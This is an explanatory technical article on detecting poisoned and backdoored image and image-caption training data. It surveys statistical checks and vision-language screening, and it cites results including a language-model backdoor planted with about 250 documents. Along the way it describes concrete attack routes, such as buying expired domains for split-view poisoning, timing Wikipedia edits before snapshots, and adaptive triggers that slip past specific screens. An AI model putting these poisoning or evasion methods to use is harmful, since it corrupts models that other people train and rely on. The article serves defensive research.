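# Screening training data for poisoned samples with multimodal models

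## Poisoned training data and the signals it leaves

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. Image models usually learn from pictures paired with either a label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "airplane", or a free-text caption. A poisoned sample is a pair that someone has inserted or altered to change what the trained model does. The victim model is the model that will learn from the data and that the attacker wants to affect.

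Many poisoned samples are meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model trained on them shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a small patch or a faint distortion. The model works normally without it, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the backdoor. This is one reason to screen the data for poison before training.

Methods for finding poisoned samples fall broadly into statistical and semantic checks. A statistical check searches for unusual patterns in the data, or in how a model behaves on them, without considering what an image means. A semantic check tests whether an image's content fits its label or caption. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, can run semantic checks on far more samples than a human reviewer could. A model used this way is called the screening model.

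### How a dataset comes together, and where an outsider can alter it

To make a small labelled dataset, someone gathers pictures and annotators label each one from a preset list. An attacker can reach such a dataset mainly through the people who make it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) name infiltrated contractors as a possible route into the data used for fine-tuning language models, the later, smaller round of training. They add that researchers have done less work on how practical this route is.

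Web-scale datasets are far more exposed. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion image-caption pairs, but because of storage, privacy and copyright constraints, its maintainers publish only an index of web addresses, each with the text that a program extracted from the page around the image. Users download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later, and nothing guarantees that an address still leads to the same image.

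Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how to exploit this gap with an attack they call split-view poisoning. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures from the addresses listed in the index. The attacker can't change the captions, which are stored in the index, so they look for addresses whose captions already mention the desired class and replace the pictures there. At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. To test the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in a local copy and trained a version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions. In 60% of their attempts, the trained model put a chosen image in the class they wanted.

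Their other attack, frontrunning, works on sites that anyone can edit. Dataset builders use snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a known schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a moderator reverts the page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Their estimate leaves out account bans and edit rate limits.

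The work was a demonstration, so the researchers made no edits to Wikipedia, and the domains they bought returned only an error message. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone else had already carried out such an attack. In Conceptual Captions, which has about three million pairs, only one domain matched the pattern, and it belonged to a domain squatter who was serving advertisements. It is therefore a little odd that INSS (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists the work among real-world poisoning cases. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American and allied security agencies, more accurately describes both routes as viable threats that need little sophistication.

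Defences have since improved unevenly. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if even one byte of the image changes, but three datasets that appeared after the first release of the 2023 paper came without them. Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, and many of the mismatches presumably come from harmless resizing or re-encoding. Hashes also can't detect an image that was already malicious when the maintainers indexed it. Screening the content itself could help with both problems.

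Newer research mostly concerns how little poison an attacker needs. In a text-only experiment, Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in every one, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks CLIP-type models through the captions, reports a similar pattern. When the researchers enlarged the dataset at a fixed poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the data), attack success climbed quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. If success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples for images too, a screen that removes 99% of the poison from a billion-image dataset may still leave enough for an attack.

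### Kinds of poison

The attacker can change the picture, the text or both.

- **Label flipping** changes the label and leaves the picture alone. Example: an ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "airplane".
- **A dirty-label backdoor** adds a trigger to the picture and also changes the label to the attacker's target class. Example: a frog with a small patch in one corner, labelled "airplane".
- **Clean-label poison** alters the picture and keeps a label that still fits what a person sees. Example: an airplane with faint stripes across it, labelled "airplane".
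- **A poisoned image-caption pair** carries the attack into free text. Example: a frog with a patch, captioned "an airplane waiting on the runway".

The first two are dirty-label poison, since the label contradicts the picture. Poisoned image-caption pairs can be dirty-label or clean-label. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), the standard attack adds a trigger to 1,500 images from Conceptual Captions and replaces each caption with one for the target class. A variant keeps the original captions, which makes it clean-label.

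An attacker who wants a model to misclassify one particular picture can poison captions without using a trigger. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes how an attacker can search the dataset for captions that mention the desired class, then pair the picture with many of them. Carlini and Terzis had introduced this type of attack in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), using datasets of 3 million and 15 million captioned images from the web. None of their poisoned models scored significantly lower on the standard accuracy test, so a developer who looked only at that score would have had no warning.

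### Poison and honest mistakes

Every large dataset contains accidental labelling errors. Annotators make mistakes, and automatic captioning picks up the wrong text. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2023) defines a noisy label as an incorrect label on an unchanged image. A label flipped by an attacker also fits this definition, so nobody can tell from one mislabelled image whether an attacker or an annotator was responsible.

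Poisoned samples differ from ordinary mistakes in their purpose and in how the errors are distributed. Large models tolerate many random mistakes, but a tiny number of coordinated errors can produce a specific failure. A consistent pattern of errors is still weak evidence of malice, because honest errors also cluster when people confuse similar things in similar ways.

In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a statistical check and a semantic check treated accidental labelling errors very differently. The researchers poisoned 9% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and gave wrong labels to another 10%. SCAn, the statistical check, had found 95% of the poisoned samples when they were the only problem, but it found 46% of all the bad samples in the mixture. Poison made up a little under half of the bad samples, so this result is consistent with SCAn still catching most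 of the poison and missing nearly all the accidental errors. The researchers' own semantic check, which puts questions to a vision-language model, found 99% of the bad samples but could not tell poison from accidental errors. This hardly matters to someone who only wants clean data, but a team that wants to know whether it is under attack needs more evidence than a mismatch between a picture and its label.

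### The frog and its three signals

The patched frog from the list above is a photograph of a frog with a small patch in one corner, labelled "airplane", in a dataset of ten classes. Zhu and colleagues built almost the same attack on CIFAR-10, following an older method called BadNets. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and the trigger is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right corner. They put the trigger on 500 pictures from each of the nine other classes and relabelled them all with the target class, giving 4,500 poisoned samples among 50,000. The poisoned frogs, trucks and cats have little in common except the white square, so the victim model learns to treat the square as a sign of an airplane.

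Three things are wrong with the frog, and each can occur without the others.

**The content and the label disagree.** For example, the picture shows a frog but the label is "airplane". A semantic check can detect this mismatch from a single image-label pair, without using the rest of the dataset or noticing the trigger patch, because the patch leaves the subject of the photograph intact.

**The picture contains an artefact.** Here it is a white square, visible when the image is large enough. Other triggers in the same study are harder to spot: a cartoon blended in at a tenth of full strength, a faint pattern of stripes, or a slight, smooth warping of the whole image. Statistical checks can measure such traces. One separates each picture into coarse and fine patterns and looks for the residue of editing. Another, STRIP, lays random pictures over the suspect one and tracks how a trained model's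 predictions change. An ordinary picture of a frog soon becomes hard to classify, but the model still classifies one with the white square as "airplane".

**The pattern repeats** across thousands of pictures, which share the same square and the same wrong label. A statistical check can detect this by passing every image labeled "airplane" through a trained model and comparing the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent the images. If the embeddings form two clusters, one may be the real airplanes and the other the frogs and trucks with the square added. A single poisoned sample does not form a cluster. A repeated pattern can also be innocent, such as a photo agency's watermark.

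A sample with a flipped label and no trigger has a mismatch between image and label but no artefact. Clean-label poison does contain an artefact, usually repeated across samples, but a semantic check won't detect it because the text is true. If an attacker pairs one chosen picture with fifty false captions, every pair is mismatched and the picture itself is the repeated element.

Vision-language models can test for the mismatch in two ways. CLIP and similar models compare embeddings. One part of the model turns the picture into a list of numbers *I*, another turns a sentence such as "a photo of an airplane" into a list *T* of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, *I·T* / (‖*I*‖‖*T*‖). A higher score means a better match, and the user flags every pair that scores below a chosen threshold. Other models answer questions in words. Shown the frog, such a model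 can describe the picture or answer a question that the label suggests, such as whether the object was built to fly, and a program compares the reply with what the label implies. Comparing embeddings takes one pass per image but gives only a single number. Asking questions takes several passes and can bring out details that a single score obscures, but the model may answer wrongly.

### Four measures, counted on 100 images

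Suppose a dataset has 100 images, of which 10 are poisoned, and a screen flags 12.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 3 | 87 | 90 |

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that the screen flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, 3 of 90, or about 3%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, 9 of 12, or 75%. The first two describe the screen, while precision also depends on how common poisoned samples are and drops as they get rarer.

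On the CIFAR-10 version of the frog, Zhu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.9% and a false positive rate of 2.75% for the question-answering screen. With 4,500 poisoned and 45,500 clean pictures, those rates give a precision of roughly 78%, so more than one in five of the discarded pictures were clean. Comparing CLIP embeddings found only 42% of the poisoned pictures, at a false positive rate of 2%. These results date from 2023 and are for very small pictures. On larger pictures from ImageNet, the CLIP method found 81%.

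Attack success rate measures how often the trained victim model does what the attacker wanted when the attack is tried. If the white square is added to 100 new pictures, none of them of airplanes, and the model labels 96 of them "airplane", the rate is 96%. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) uses "banana" as the target, so the rate there is the percentage of patched pictures that the model labels "banana".

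Without any screening, the attack in the CIFAR-10 experiment succeeded 96% of the time, and the victim model still classified 92% of clean pictures correctly. STRIP and another statistical check, SPECTRE, each removed about 94% of the patched pictures, which left some 260 or 270 in place. After retraining, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with the data screened by STRIP and 72% of the time with the data screened by SPECTRE. The gap may come from which samples each check missed, or just from differences between the two training runs. Because the true positive rate was about 94% in both cases, only training a model on the screened data showed whether the backdoor still worked.

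## The statistical checks and what they need

Most statistical checks measure repetition, such as the white square and wrong label shared by the patched frogs and trucks in the CIFAR-10 example. Nearly all of the checks below date from 2018 to 2023. The choice among them depends more on the inputs they need than on their mathematics. A check may need a model trained on the suspect data, a subset of images verified as clean, or a guess at the poisoning rate. Training the model takes compute, the clean subset has to come from a source the attacker couldn't reach, and nobody knows the poisoning rate of a dataset they have just downloaded.

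### Checks on the features of a trained model

In activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn, the defender first trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data, poison included, then passes every training image back through it and records the embedding from one of the last layers. Real airplanes and patched frogs should have different embeddings, because the classifier relies on features such as wings for the airplanes and on the white square for the frogs.

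In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues take all the embeddings with one label, compress them to a few dimensions and use k-means to sort them into two groups, each around its own centre. K-means produces two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poison. The test that needs the least computation compares the groups' sizes. In their experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while a class with 10% poison should split about 90 to 10. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. They suggest treating a class as suspicious if its score is above about 0.10 to 0.15. The test that needs the most computation retrains the model without the doubtful group, then uses the new model to classify that group.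 If it classifies most of the images labelled "airplane" as frogs, they are probably poison.

On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned and legitimate samples fell into different groups more than 99% of the time. The method needs no clean data, but it assumes that poisoned samples are a minority of their class, and the size test needs an upper limit on the share an attacker could have poisoned.

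Clustering stops working when the clean and poisoned groups overlap, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) illustrates with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Clean classes can also split into clusters without any poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for clean image sets and for sets with triggered images mixed in, and many of the clean sets scored higher. This was a harsher test than the method was designed for, because the triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained models and no poison had shaped the embeddings.

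**Spectral signatures** give every sample a score instead of a group. In the version by Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, *R*(*x*ᵢ) is the embedding of image *i* and *R̄* is the mean embedding of all images with the same label. Subtracting *R̄* from each embedding gives the centred features, which form the rows of a matrix *M*. The top right singular vector of *M*, written *v*, is the direction in which the centred features vary most. The score is the squared projection onto it:

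τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

The defender supplies an upper bound *m* on the number of poisoned images, deletes the 1.5*m* highest-scoring images from each class, and retrains from scratch.

The check relies on the poisoned points being far enough from the rest to stretch the whole cloud towards them, so that *v* points at the poison. Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Suppose poison makes up a fraction ε of the class and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the group means is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the score puts all but a fraction ε of each group on the correct side. This condition requires the means to be about 7.7σ apart at 10% poison and about 24σ apart at 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the check may work with a smaller gap, although rarer poison is still harder to find.

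In the CIFAR-10 tests, the target class had 5,000 clean images and 250 or 500 poisoned ones, and most runs left ten or fewer poisoned images. The worst run among the main results left 57 of 250, but the retrained model misclassified only 2% of triggered test images. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the defender has to train a model first. The procedure also deletes many clean images because the defender doesn't know the target class. With *m* = 500, it removes 750 images from each of ten classes, or 7,500 in total, of which at most 500 are poisoned.

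Some attacks evade spectral signatures. The poisoned images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) show no trigger and have correct labels. Researchers specified the poisoned class and allowed the defence to flag 135 of 800 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned ones. Spectral signatures are still used, for example on training data for code models in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

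**SPECTRE** (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses a more basic weakness. Photographs of airplanes differ a lot in sky, runway and angle, and this ordinary variation can hide a small cluster of frogs. The paper measured the effect with a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. The attack worked 63% of the time with 125 poisoned images, but spectral signatures removed the backdoor reliably only when there were about 512 or more. With 64 to 256 poisoned images, the check deleted clean images instead, and the retrained model was more vulnerable than with no defence. An attacker can also divide the poison into groups with different trigger pixels, so that no single direction captures all of it.

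SPECTRE therefore removes the ordinary variation before it scores anything:

1. It projects the embeddings onto a smaller number of leading directions. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 embeddings of 4,096 dimensions, far too few to estimate how all the dimensions vary together.
2. It estimates the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean embeddings with robust statistics, which tolerate a small fraction of corrupt data.
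3. It "whitens" each embedding *h* by computing *h̃* = Σ̂^(−1/2)(*h* − μ̂). Clean samples now vary about equally in every direction, so a direction with extra variance is suspicious.
4. It scores each sample with a formula adapted from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019):

τᵢ = *h̃*ᵢᵀ*Q* *h̃*ᵢ / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp(α(Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

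Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue and *I* is the identity matrix. α controls how much weight the high-variance directions get. With α = 0 the score depends only on the length of *h̃*, and with infinite α only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues chose α = 4. Of 500 one-pixel poisoned images, filtering with α = 4 left none in the training data, while filtering by the top direction alone left 118, even after whitening.

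Like its predecessor, SPECTRE needs a model trained on the suspect data and a guess at the poisoning rate, which it uses both to compute the robust estimate and to set how many samples to delete. It also needs a good choice of dimensions in step 1 and clean embeddings that roughly follow a bell curve once projected. The results vary by dataset. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies small synthetic training sets condensed from large ones, SPECTRE separated the poisoned samples on pictures of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on a third dataset, STL10, never exceeded 50%.

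**SCAn**, which Tang and colleagues published in 2021, treats each embedding as a class identity plus a variation such as pose or lighting, and assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates that distribution using a small verified clean set, but doesn't need to know the poisoning rate. For each class, a likelihood-ratio test then checks whether one identity or a mixture of two better explains the embeddings. If two identities fit one class unusually well, that class is the probable target and the smaller group is suspect.

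SCAn's designers were worried about source-specific triggers, which work only on images of one class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes these as stealthier than triggers that work on any image. But the poisoned samples still have to form a group for SCAn to detect them. Accidental labelling errors come from many classes and form no such group, which probably explains why SCAn missed so many of them in Zhu and colleagues' mixed dataset. SCAn also failed to identify the target class reliably in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*.

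### Checks that disturb the image or the training

STRIP (2019) was designed to check inputs to a deployed model, but a defender can also run it on training images. The defender blends the suspect image with random clean images, passes each blend through a model trained on the suspect data, and computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to class *i*. The average entropy over the blends is high for an ordinary frog, because the model spreads its probability over several classes. It is low for a patched frog, because the model still confidently predicts "airplane". The defender uses images known to be clean both as overlays and to set the threshold, so STRIP requires a trained model and a clean subset, but not the poisoning rate.

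The entropy check assumes that the trigger survives blending and dominates the rest of the picture. The attack in *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) violates this assumption, and its triggered images have an entropy distribution similar to that of clean images. In a test with 5,000 clean and 500 triggered samples, the attack also left no clear gap between the two groups' spectral scores.

Frequency analysis, which Zeng and colleagues applied to backdoors in 2021, needs no model trained on the suspect data and ignores the labels. It uses a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves. Natural photographs have little energy at the finest scales, and the hard edges of a pasted square add more. The defender adds random patches, noise and overlays to copies of clean images, then trains a small classifier to tell the originals from the copies by their transforms.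 The classifier then scores the suspect images. The method requires clean images of a similar kind, but the defender doesn't need to know the poisoning rate. An attacker can defeat it with a smooth trigger, and it cannot detect attacks that change only the label.

In confusion training, from Qi and colleagues in 2023, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and repeatedly interrupts with batches from a small clean set whose labels are random. The random labels disrupt what the model has learned about how frogs and airplanes look, but not its response to the white square, because no clean image contains one. Eventually the model can no longer reproduce the labels of most ordinary images but still assigns "airplane" to anything with the square, so the defender treats the samples it still fits as suspect.

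This method needs a clean subset and extra training on the suspect data, but it doesn't need the poisoning rate. It also needs a trigger that the model can learn separately from the normal content of the pictures, which flipped labels with no shared trigger don't provide. The clean subset must not contain triggered images, or the random labels would erase the backdoor along with everything else.

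Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE are still baselines in research from October 2026. Zhu and colleagues compared the other four with their question-answering screen in 2023.

### Local density in image-text data

The class-by-class checks can't be applied directly to captioned web images, which have no fixed classes. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (ICLR 2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues used general-purpose outlier detection instead. They trained CLIP on a poisoned version of Conceptual Captions, using the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they could still download. In the main test, they poisoned 0.01% of the pairs (about 230), with a 16-by-16-pixel patch as the trigger and "banana" as the target. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time.

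CLIP's training pulls pairs with similar content together and pushes others apart. The patched pictures share a strong feature that almost nothing else has, so their embeddings form a small cluster far from the rest. Each poisoned picture would have a couple of hundred close neighbours in the full dataset, but it usually has none in a random batch. With 1,024 samples and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance that all the others are clean is 0.9999¹⁰²³, or about 90%. The poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are then clean samples that are far away.

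To compute the score, the defender compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of the images and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs. Let *d*ₖ(*q*) be the distance from image *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, with *k* = 16. This distance alone already works as a score. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, compares it with the same distance for each of the neighbours *o*:

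SLOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σₒ *d*ₖ(*q*) / *d*ₖ(*o*)

A value near 1 means that the area around *q* is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours, while a value of 3 means that *q* is roughly three times as isolated as they are. The DAO variant raises each ratio to the power of the estimated number of dimensions around *o*, because the same ratio of distances implies a larger difference in density in more dimensions.

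Huang and colleagues mostly report AUC, the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, SLOF and DAO both reached 99.86%, and plain distance reached 99.75%. The detection step of SafeCLIP, an earlier defence designed for CLIP, reached 83%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the poisoned samples, SLOF flagged 0.25% of the clean samples.

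At that false positive rate, a quarter of one percent, the method flags about 5,750 clean pairs out of 2.3 million, along with some 220 poisoned ones, so its precision is under 4%. The low precision didn't matter much for the trained model. When Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained, attack success fell from 100% to zero and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Deleting 1% was enough for the patch trigger, and about 5% for the other triggers they tried.

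One reason the deletions did little harm is that many of the outliers were junk, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available. The researchers also found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. When they reconstructed a trigger from the cake and pasted it on ImageNet pictures, a public OpenCLIP model matched 99% of them to that caption. As a control, they tried the same procedure for "great white shark" on their own model and got 45% and 13%, compared with 92% for the cake. Nobody seems to have planted the cake pictures. A screen for poison will also find accidental triggers like this, which the defender probably wants to remove anyway.

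The method needs a CLIP model trained on the suspect data, but it doesn't need a clean subset, and scoring doesn't require knowing the poisoning rate. The main assumption is that poisoned samples are rare within each batch. At a poisoning rate of 10%, SLOF's AUC dropped to 63% because poisoned pictures increasingly had other poisoned pictures as neighbours. Raising *k* to 256 restored the AUC to 99.99%. A 10% poisoning rate is unrealistic for web data, so poisoned pictures with true captions are a more practical concern. When the attacker patched only pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, catching 95% of the poisoned pictures meant flagging 11% of the clean data.

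Detection accuracy also depends on the image encoder. On that clean-label attack, AUC fell from 97% with a ResNet-50 to 71% with a vision transformer, although the attack rarely worked on the transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest screening with a ResNet-50 whatever the final model will be.

They also tried an adaptive attack in which the attacker controls training and penalises high outlier scores, and detection improved to 100%. They argue that an attacker would have to disguise the poison in every possible batch. This is plausible, but they made only one attempt with one trigger, and they did not test a trigger designed from the start to blend in.

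Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took about 15 minutes on four A100 processors. Cognitive Distillation, which searches each image for the smallest part that preserves the model's output, took 11.2 hours. The 15 minutes don't include pre-training the CLIP model, which took about 100 GPU-hours. If scoring and pre-training time both grew in proportion to the data, five billion pairs would need roughly 2,200 GPU-hours for scoring and over 200,000 for pre-training. Almost all the compute at web scale would therefore go to training a model that the defender may discard.

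### Auditing labels when the images are untouched

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam tested whether the defender needs that model. They studied FLIP, a 2023 attack by Jha, Hayase and Oh that changes only labels. The attacker trains "expert" models on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor, records how their parameters change, and then searches for labels on the *clean* images that would push a new model along the same path. On CIFAR-10, 1,500 wrong labels among 50,000 made the trigger work 99.7% of the time. The trigger appears nowhere in the training data, so frequency analysis has no artefact to measure.

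The experiment held the attack, the labels and the checks fixed and changed only the source of the embeddings. One source was the classifier that activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE normally use, trained on the poisoned labels. Another was DINOv2, a public image model that was trained on unlabelled pictures and does not use the dataset's labels. Dey and Islam tested a small and a larger version of it. As a control, they added the same classifier trained on correct labels, which no real defender would have.

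They ran four checks from two families. A neighbour check counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. A prototype check averages the embeddings in each class and measures how much closer the image lies to another class's average than to its own. Their preferred version of the prototype check first drops the 20% of each class farthest from its centre and recomputes the average. The figures below give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.03 for a random one. They are for the pair where the attacker wants dogs with the trigger classified as cats.

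| Check | Classifier trained on poisoned labels | DINOv2, small version | Classifier trained on correct labels (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Both checks are close to useless on the poisoned classifier's embeddings. Fitting a model to false labels rearranges its embeddings until those labels look right, and the control shows that the architecture is not the cause. The neighbour check's AUC rose from 0.546, barely above chance, with the poisoned classifier to 0.967 with DINOv2 and 0.995 with the control.

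The feature space mattered more than the statistic, since no choice of statistic made up for the poisoned space. But Dey and Islam's claim that "the space decides" is a little too strong. Moving the neighbour check to DINOv2 raised its score by 0.30, and then switching to trimmed prototypes added another 0.38. The statistic seems to matter a great deal, but only once the space is good. Their claim also covers only checks that compare an image with its assigned label. Activation clustering relies on structure that the poisoned classifier creates, so it got worse on DINOv2 for this pair, and its AUC within the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122.

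Dey and Islam then retrained the victim model on the data each screen kept. When the attack aimed to make the model classify trucks as deer, SPECTRE cut its success rate from 99.7% to 1.0% by deleting 10,000 images, a fifth of every class. Trimmed prototypes cut it to 0.2% by deleting 2,981 images, and left clean accuracy 1.3 points higher. Neither screen removed the attack on the dog and cat pair. Its success rate was still 51% after SPECTRE and 24% after the prototype check, while a model trained on correct labels makes the same mistake 6% of the time. When SPECTRE was given the target class, its detection on the dog and cat pair became roughly competitive.

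AUC was a poor predictor of attack success after retraining. On dogs and cats, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a higher AUC than trimmed prototypes (0.959 versus 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of samples, attack success after retraining was 67% with Confident Learning and 26% with trimmed prototypes. The difference arose because AUC averages over the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only the top-ranked samples.

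The prototype check was also easier to evade. Once the attacker knew the scoring rule, the prototype check found 1.4% of the flipped labels on dogs and cats, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips. But switching to a check the attacker hadn't targeted didn't reliably improve the retrained model.

One pass through the small DINOv2 took 8% of the time of a training run, so screening and training together take about as long as 1.08 training runs, compared with 2 for SPECTRE. However, the evidence covers only one dataset, one architecture and one trigger that worked. DINOv2 also handles CIFAR-10-style pictures very well, with 96.3% accuracy from nearest neighbours alone. Its embeddings may group the classes much less cleanly on medical scans or satellite images, but Dey and Islam did not test that.

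### Requirements and blind spots

| Check | Model trained on suspect data? | Verified clean subset? | Poisoning rate? | Known blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering (2018) | Yes | No | Upper limit, for the size test | Subtle triggers; clean classes that split naturally |
| Spectral signatures (2018) | Yes | No | Upper limit | Small amounts of poison; several triggers at once; hidden triggers |
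| STRIP (2019) | Yes | Yes | No | Triggers that don't dominate a blended image |
| SPECTRE (2021) | Yes | No | Yes | Uneven results across datasets; many clean deletions when the target class is unknown |
| SCAn (2021) | Yes | Yes | No | Scattered label errors; poison that forms no separate group |
| Frequency analysis (2021) | No | Yes | No | Smooth triggers; changes to labels only |
| Confusion training (2023) | Yes, with added random labels | Yes | No | Wrong labels without a shared trigger; a contaminated clean subset |
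| Local density (2025) | Yes, a CLIP model | No | No, but high rates need a larger *k* | Some clean-label poison; weaker with a vision transformer |
| Label audit on DINOv2 (2026) | No | No | No | Attackers who know the scoring rule; similar classes; possibly unfamiliar kinds of image |

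## Asking a multimodal model whether image and label agree

Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC) is the question-answering screen that Zhu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and presented at ICLR 2024. It judges each image-label pair separately, and doesn't need a clean subset, an estimate of the poisoning rate or a model trained on the suspect data.

The method has three steps:

1. A program prepares the questions. Two are general requests for a description, which it draws at random from a list of templates. The others are specific to the label. GPT-3.5, the text model behind ChatGPT at the time, receives the class names and writes yes-or-no questions for each, with the instruction that a correct label should lead to the answer "yes". CIFAR-10 gets four such questions per class.
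2. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, looks at the picture and answers every question.
3. A program checks the replies. For the yes-or-no questions it searches the reply for the word "yes" or "no". For the descriptions, GPT-3.5 receives the description and the label, and judges whether they refer to the same object.

The matching score is the share of questions with the expected reply:

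*s* = (number of expected replies) / (number of questions)

VDC removes the sample if *s* is below 0.5. A score of exactly 0.5 is enough to stay in.

### Six questions about the frog

The table below applies this to three pictures labeled "airplane": the patched frog, a sharp photograph of an airplane, and a blurred one. The first three questions are close to ones in VDC's templates and prompts. The other three questions and all the replies are made up for illustration.

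| Question | Patched frog | Sharp airplane | Blurred airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the image briefly. | "A frog on a leaf" (unexpected) | "A plane in the sky" (expected) | "A grey shape in fog" (unexpected) |
| Summarise the image in a few words. | "A small green frog" (unexpected) | "A passenger jet" (expected) | "A bird in flight" (unexpected) |
| Can the object be used to fly in the air? | No (unexpected) | Yes (expected) | Yes (expected) |
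| Does the object have wings? | No (unexpected) | Yes (expected) | Yes (expected) |
| Are engines visible? | No (unexpected) | No (unexpected) | No (unexpected) |
| Does the object have a smooth surface? | Yes (expected) | Yes (expected) | No (unexpected) |
| **Score** | **1/6 = 0.17, flagged** | **5/6 = 0.83, kept** | **2/6 = 0.33, flagged** |

The frog is flagged even though its surface is smooth, because one expected reply is not enough to pass. The sharp airplane passes despite an unexpected reply to the question about engines. The blurred airplane is a false positive. Its image is unaltered and its label is correct, but the model can't make out enough detail to confirm the label.

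Asking several questions reduces false flags because one wrong reply is rarely enough to flag a clean image. If each reply about a clean image is right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, a single question would wrongly flag 20% of clean images. With six questions, at least four replies must be wrong, which happens 1.7% of the time. With eight, at least five must be wrong, which happens about 1% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, because blur in an image can cause several wrong replies, so voting helps least with unclear images, where mistakes are most likely.

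### Results on three datasets

Zhu and colleagues tested VDC on CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet. ImageNet-100 has 100 randomly chosen classes with 500 training images each. ImageNet-Dog has ten dog breeds with 800 images each, and tests whether the method can separate similar classes.

They used six attacks, three of which have triggers that they class as visible: a white square (BadNets), a faint Hello Kitty cartoon (Blended), and a computed pattern in the shape of the Apple logo (TrojanNN). The other three have triggers that are hard to see: stripes (SIG), noise that differs from image to image (SSBA), and a slight warping (WaNet). In every case they changed the label to the target class, even for SIG, whose inventors designed it to work without changing labels. The tests therefore cover only dirty-label poison, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that VDC is unsuitable for clean-label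 attacks.

The figures below are averages over the six attacks at poisoning rates of 9% to 10%. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Method | Given a 4% clean subset? | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDC | No | 99.91% / 2.75% | 99.94% / 1.55% | 98.68% / 4.12% |
| Confusion training | Yes | 97.94% / 0.48% | 80.67% / 0.41% | 63.20% / 0.70% |
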